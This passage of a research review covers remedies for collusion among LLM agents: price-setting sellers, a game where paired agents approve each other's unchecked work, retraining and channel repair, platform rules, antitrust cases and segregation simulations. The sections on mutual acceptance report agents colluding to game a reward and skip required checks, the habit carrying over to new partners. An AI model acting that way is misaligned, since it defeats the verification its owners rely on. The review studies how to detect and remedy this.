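The warning was a sentence about monitoring in the prompt. In the damages condition, the program subtracted an expected penalty from each seller's profit. The penalty grew with how far and how long the seller had charged more than the competitive price. Sellers saw only the reduced profit and didn't know the formula. In the last condition, a third seller set random prices centred on 1.47.

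| Remedy | Average price, "don't undermine profitability" | Average price, "lower prices sell more" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Hidden damages | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Random competitor | 1.33 | 1.29 |

With the first wording, the warning removed more than half of the rise above the competitive price, and the damages removed most of it. With the second, prices were below the competitive price from the start, so there was nothing to remedy. A regulator who had tested only sellers with the second wording would have concluded that neither the warning nor the damages lowered prices.

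The damages were effective although they took less than 5% of profit on average in the last 50 rounds, and Garra found no sign in the sellers' plans that they had noticed a regulator. The sellers may have learned only that high prices earned less. Sellers that misjudged demand would have learned the same, so this remedy doesn't identify the cause either.

The random competitor had the largest effect, but it also took buyers from the other two sellers. Garra calculates that the competitive price with this third seller is 1.38, so competition alone would account for a drop of about 0.09 from the usual 1.47, but under the first wording the price fell by 0.40. Some of the remaining drop may have occurred because the newcomer ignored the others' prices and so could not join a cartel. A control could omit the third seller and make buying nothing more attractive, so that the two sellers lose as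 many buyers without gaining a rival to watch.

Garra rightly calls the results exploratory, since they come from one model and seven runs per condition. They still suggest that an owner can bring down high prices by changing either the prompt or the payoffs.

### A reward for approving unchecked work

Incentives can also create the problem. In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) introduce a game in which two agents each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the complete record of how its partner did the task, but the record is too long for the channel between them, so an agent that follows the rule must reject.

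The reward favours accepting the partner's work. An agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges whether that work is right. In the version run by Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *PROVE*, the work is right 87% of the time, so accepting it without checking earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it without checking earns 1.3. Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's unchecked work at least once in about 94% of runs.

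The researchers call this collusion because both agents gain while the owner loses the check. Unlike in a price cartel, accepting benefits each agent whatever its partner does, so neither is tempted to deviate and neither needs to punish the other. The behaviour is collusion if the term is defined by outcome, but not if it requires strategies that deter deviation.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests what happens when the incentive is removed after the behaviour has formed. Cahyono saved 15 runs for each of three models at the point where both agents had accepted unchecked work twice, then resumed each run with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents did so again in the next four or five rounds.

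| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

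Pairs that had never received a reward also accepted in 0% of rounds. So the reward was needed to start the behaviour, but in two of the models it was hardly needed to keep it going.

The unexplained penalty may have had a weak effect because it gave the agents little to learn from, not because incentives no longer mattered. When the partner's work was correct, as it usually was, accepting it earned 10 − 10 = 0 points, the same as rejecting it. Rejecting earned more only when the work was faulty. The agents had just four rounds to discover this, while Garra's sellers had 300 rounds to respond to hidden damages.

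### Replacing a partner or repairing the channel

Although the results for replacing one agent are zero, the two agents in the new pair behaved differently. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unchecked work, but the old agent still accepted it in 73%, 99% or 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. The old agent had learned something that it applied to a new partner. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, mostly stop colluding when they meet a new rival.

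If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. For Gemini, mutual acceptance formed again within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs that paired an old agent with a new one, but in only 4 of 15 runs with two new agents. Using a different model for the newcomer didn't prevent this. Mutual acceptance returned in 69 of 90 such runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new.

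These results make structure and disposition harder to separate, because the reward and the impossible rule are both structure, yet they produced a disposition that outlasted the reward. That disposition is stored in the agents' memory, so wiping the memory removes it. When Cahyono deleted only part of the memory, the behaviour continued in 8 of 9 cases.

The most effective change was to repair the channel so that complete records could get through. Cahyono then planted faulty work in three rounds of every run. Agents with intact memories accepted it in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it. He describes the repair as removing the cause.

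The repair removed the obstacle to proper checking, but it also made rejecting faulty work profitable. An agent that could see the fault earned 10 points by rejecting the work and nothing by accepting it, so the test can't show whether the old habit of accepting was gone. If the experimenter shortened the channel again, agents that had lost the habit should start by rejecting, as new agents do, while agents that still had it would accept at once.

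These results all come from one game. Cahyono used only runs in which the behaviour had formed within ten rounds, and pairs that took longer might have given it up more easily. He also piloted two price markets, but new agents in them had no clear competitive starting point to return to, so he could not tell persistence from inertia.

### Training agents to follow the rule

Luo and colleagues kept the impossible rule, the channel and the reward, but changed the agents by training Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with a separate signal that depended on evidence.

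| Situation | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete record, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete record | −1 | 0 |

After the agents were trained on 192 interactions, the share of rounds in which both accepted unchecked work fell from 65% to 1% on ten task sequences not used in training. The agents did their own tasks about as well as before. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted unchecked work in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner still did so 69% of the time. This shows that the training changed the trained agent's own disposition.

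Penalising only harmful approvals would be a less reliable way to train. Suppose that, without the record, a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the partner is right with probability *p*, rejecting is better only if

λ > (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The penalty λ must be harsher when the agents are better at their work. It must exceed 11 at *p* = 0.87 and 196 at *p* = 0.99. A signal that depends on whether the agent had the evidence avoids this problem, because it always makes rejecting the better choice when the record is missing.

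Either repairing the channel or retraining the agents nearly eliminates the same group outcome, so neither the rules nor the model can be its only cause. The outcome requires both a reward for unchecked approval and agents that give in to it. Models differ in how readily they give in. On the sequences that Luo and colleagues examined, mutual acceptance across the ten models in the original study ranged from 14% of rounds for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

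The two remedies differ greatly in how much correct work gets approved. Where the record can't get through, the trained agents reject almost everything, although 87% of the work is correct. Repairing the channel lets the agents approve good work with proper evidence, so it is the better choice for an owner who can do it. Retraining is useful for an owner who can't control the partner or the channel. Wiping or restricting memory also works, but it removes whatever else the agents have learned about their tasks.

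*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* recommends certification, which depends on testing agents under the right conditions. In this game, neither trained nor untrained agents accepted unchecked work in the first round. A one-round test would therefore certify a model that accepts unchecked work in most later rounds. A useful test would have to last long enough for the agents to learn from the reward and include partners that already accept unchecked work.

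### Platform rules that reward price cuts

A marketplace can change sellers' incentives without inspecting their software. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules that show a seller to more buyers if it cuts its price. It found that such rules can help buyers, both in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers. The simulations suggested that the platform may have to take past prices into account and treat sellers unequally.

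The logit duopoly shows why a simple rule may be too weak to prevent collusion. Suppose the platform shows buyers only the cheaper seller and splits them evenly if prices are equal. A cartel would then charge about 1.80, and each seller would earn 0.276. A seller that undercut slightly would get all the buyers and earn 0.552. If collusion broke down, competition would drive the price to cost and profit to zero. The rule therefore raises the minimum discount factor needed for collusion from 0.39, at the monopoly price without the rule, to 0.50, so sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could still collude.

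The rule helps buyers only if it breaks the cartel. Their surplus would then rise to 1.00, compared with 0.715 under ordinary competition. If the cartel survived, their surplus would be 0.293, which is less than the 0.327 they get from an ordinary cartel that offers both products. A platform could strengthen the rule by continuing to favour a seller for some time after it cuts its price, which would make it harder for the other seller to punish the cut. But buyers may then sometimes see the favoured seller even when its rival is cheaper.

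### US law and shared pricing data

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but it does not prohibit high prices that result only from sellers independently watching and matching each other. According to legal scholarship reviewed by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, algorithms make this distinction harder to apply because a program may coordinate prices without any person having agreed to it.

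Enforcement has therefore concentrated on shared data. The Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' nonpublic information. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could not use such information to recommend rents, and any nonpublic data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Also in 2025, New York passed a law on shared software for setting rents, and California passed one on shared pricing software more generally.

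*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found lower prices when sellers had unequal access to data, and presents this as support for the case against RealPage. The support is indirect, because only one of the two sellers in that experiment lost access to its rival's prices, whereas the settlement restricts the information available to all users of the software. A closer test would hide nonpublic data from every seller and leave public prices visible. LLM sellers in the experiments described earlier kept prices high using only a record of past prices, so separate programs that watch public prices could escape these measures.

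The paper cites research showing that restricting the data competing firms have about consumers can also harm those consumers. Some data, such as rent records, may help firms both coordinate and compete.

### Different sellers and fewer channels

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also suggests that regulators encourage firms to use different algorithms, but the evidence from other experiments is less favourable. Mixing models had no consistent effect on profits in Lee's markets. In the two-good market without rules, the mean tier was 3.2 for mixed pairs and 3.0 for identical pairs. A regulator would need to know which combinations break up collusion, and that could change with every new model. Firms might also have to give up a better program for the sake of variety.

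Closing private channels has a more obvious drawback. Sellers in Anthropic's experiment used such a channel to fix prices, but agents that each hold part of the facts about a job candidate need one to reach a good decision. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention this as an open problem in the literature on remedies, because useful cooperation and harmful collusion can look alike from outside. A test of any restriction should therefore include a task on which the agents ought to cooperate. If closing the channel lowers prices by 10% but ruins half the joint decisions, the owner may prefer to monitor the messages instead.

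### Remedies for segregation

Far fewer experiments have tested remedies for segregation, and nearly all are simulations. Larooij and Törnberg, whose LLM agents formed partisan clusters on a simple simulated platform, tried six changes, including a chronological feed and an algorithm that promotes posts that appeal across party lines. The improvements were modest, and some changes made other outcomes worse. The feed changes in the simulated MeToo discussion also tested a remedy, but part of their effect may have been automatic.

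In the Chicago simulation, the Black–White index rose when the prompt included race and fell slightly when it didn't. In a real city or on a real platform, agents could often infer a hidden label such as race from an address, a name or the content of a post. A test of hiding labels as a remedy should therefore include such clues and check whether the agents begin to sort by them.

Old links can also preserve segregation after its cause has gone. Suppose a network like Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's grows to 175 members with an assortativity coefficient of 0.95, and the platform then hides political labels so completely that newcomers choose at random. When the network reaches 350 members, half its links are old. About 74% of all links still join members of the same group, and the coefficient is 0.475. An investigator who looked only at the whole network might conclude that the remedy had half failed,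 even though every new link was formed at random.

Removing the old links would lower the coefficient faster but could also cut useful connections. On Chirper.ai, for example, accounts cluster by language, and forcing them to mix would fill their feeds with posts in languages they don't use.
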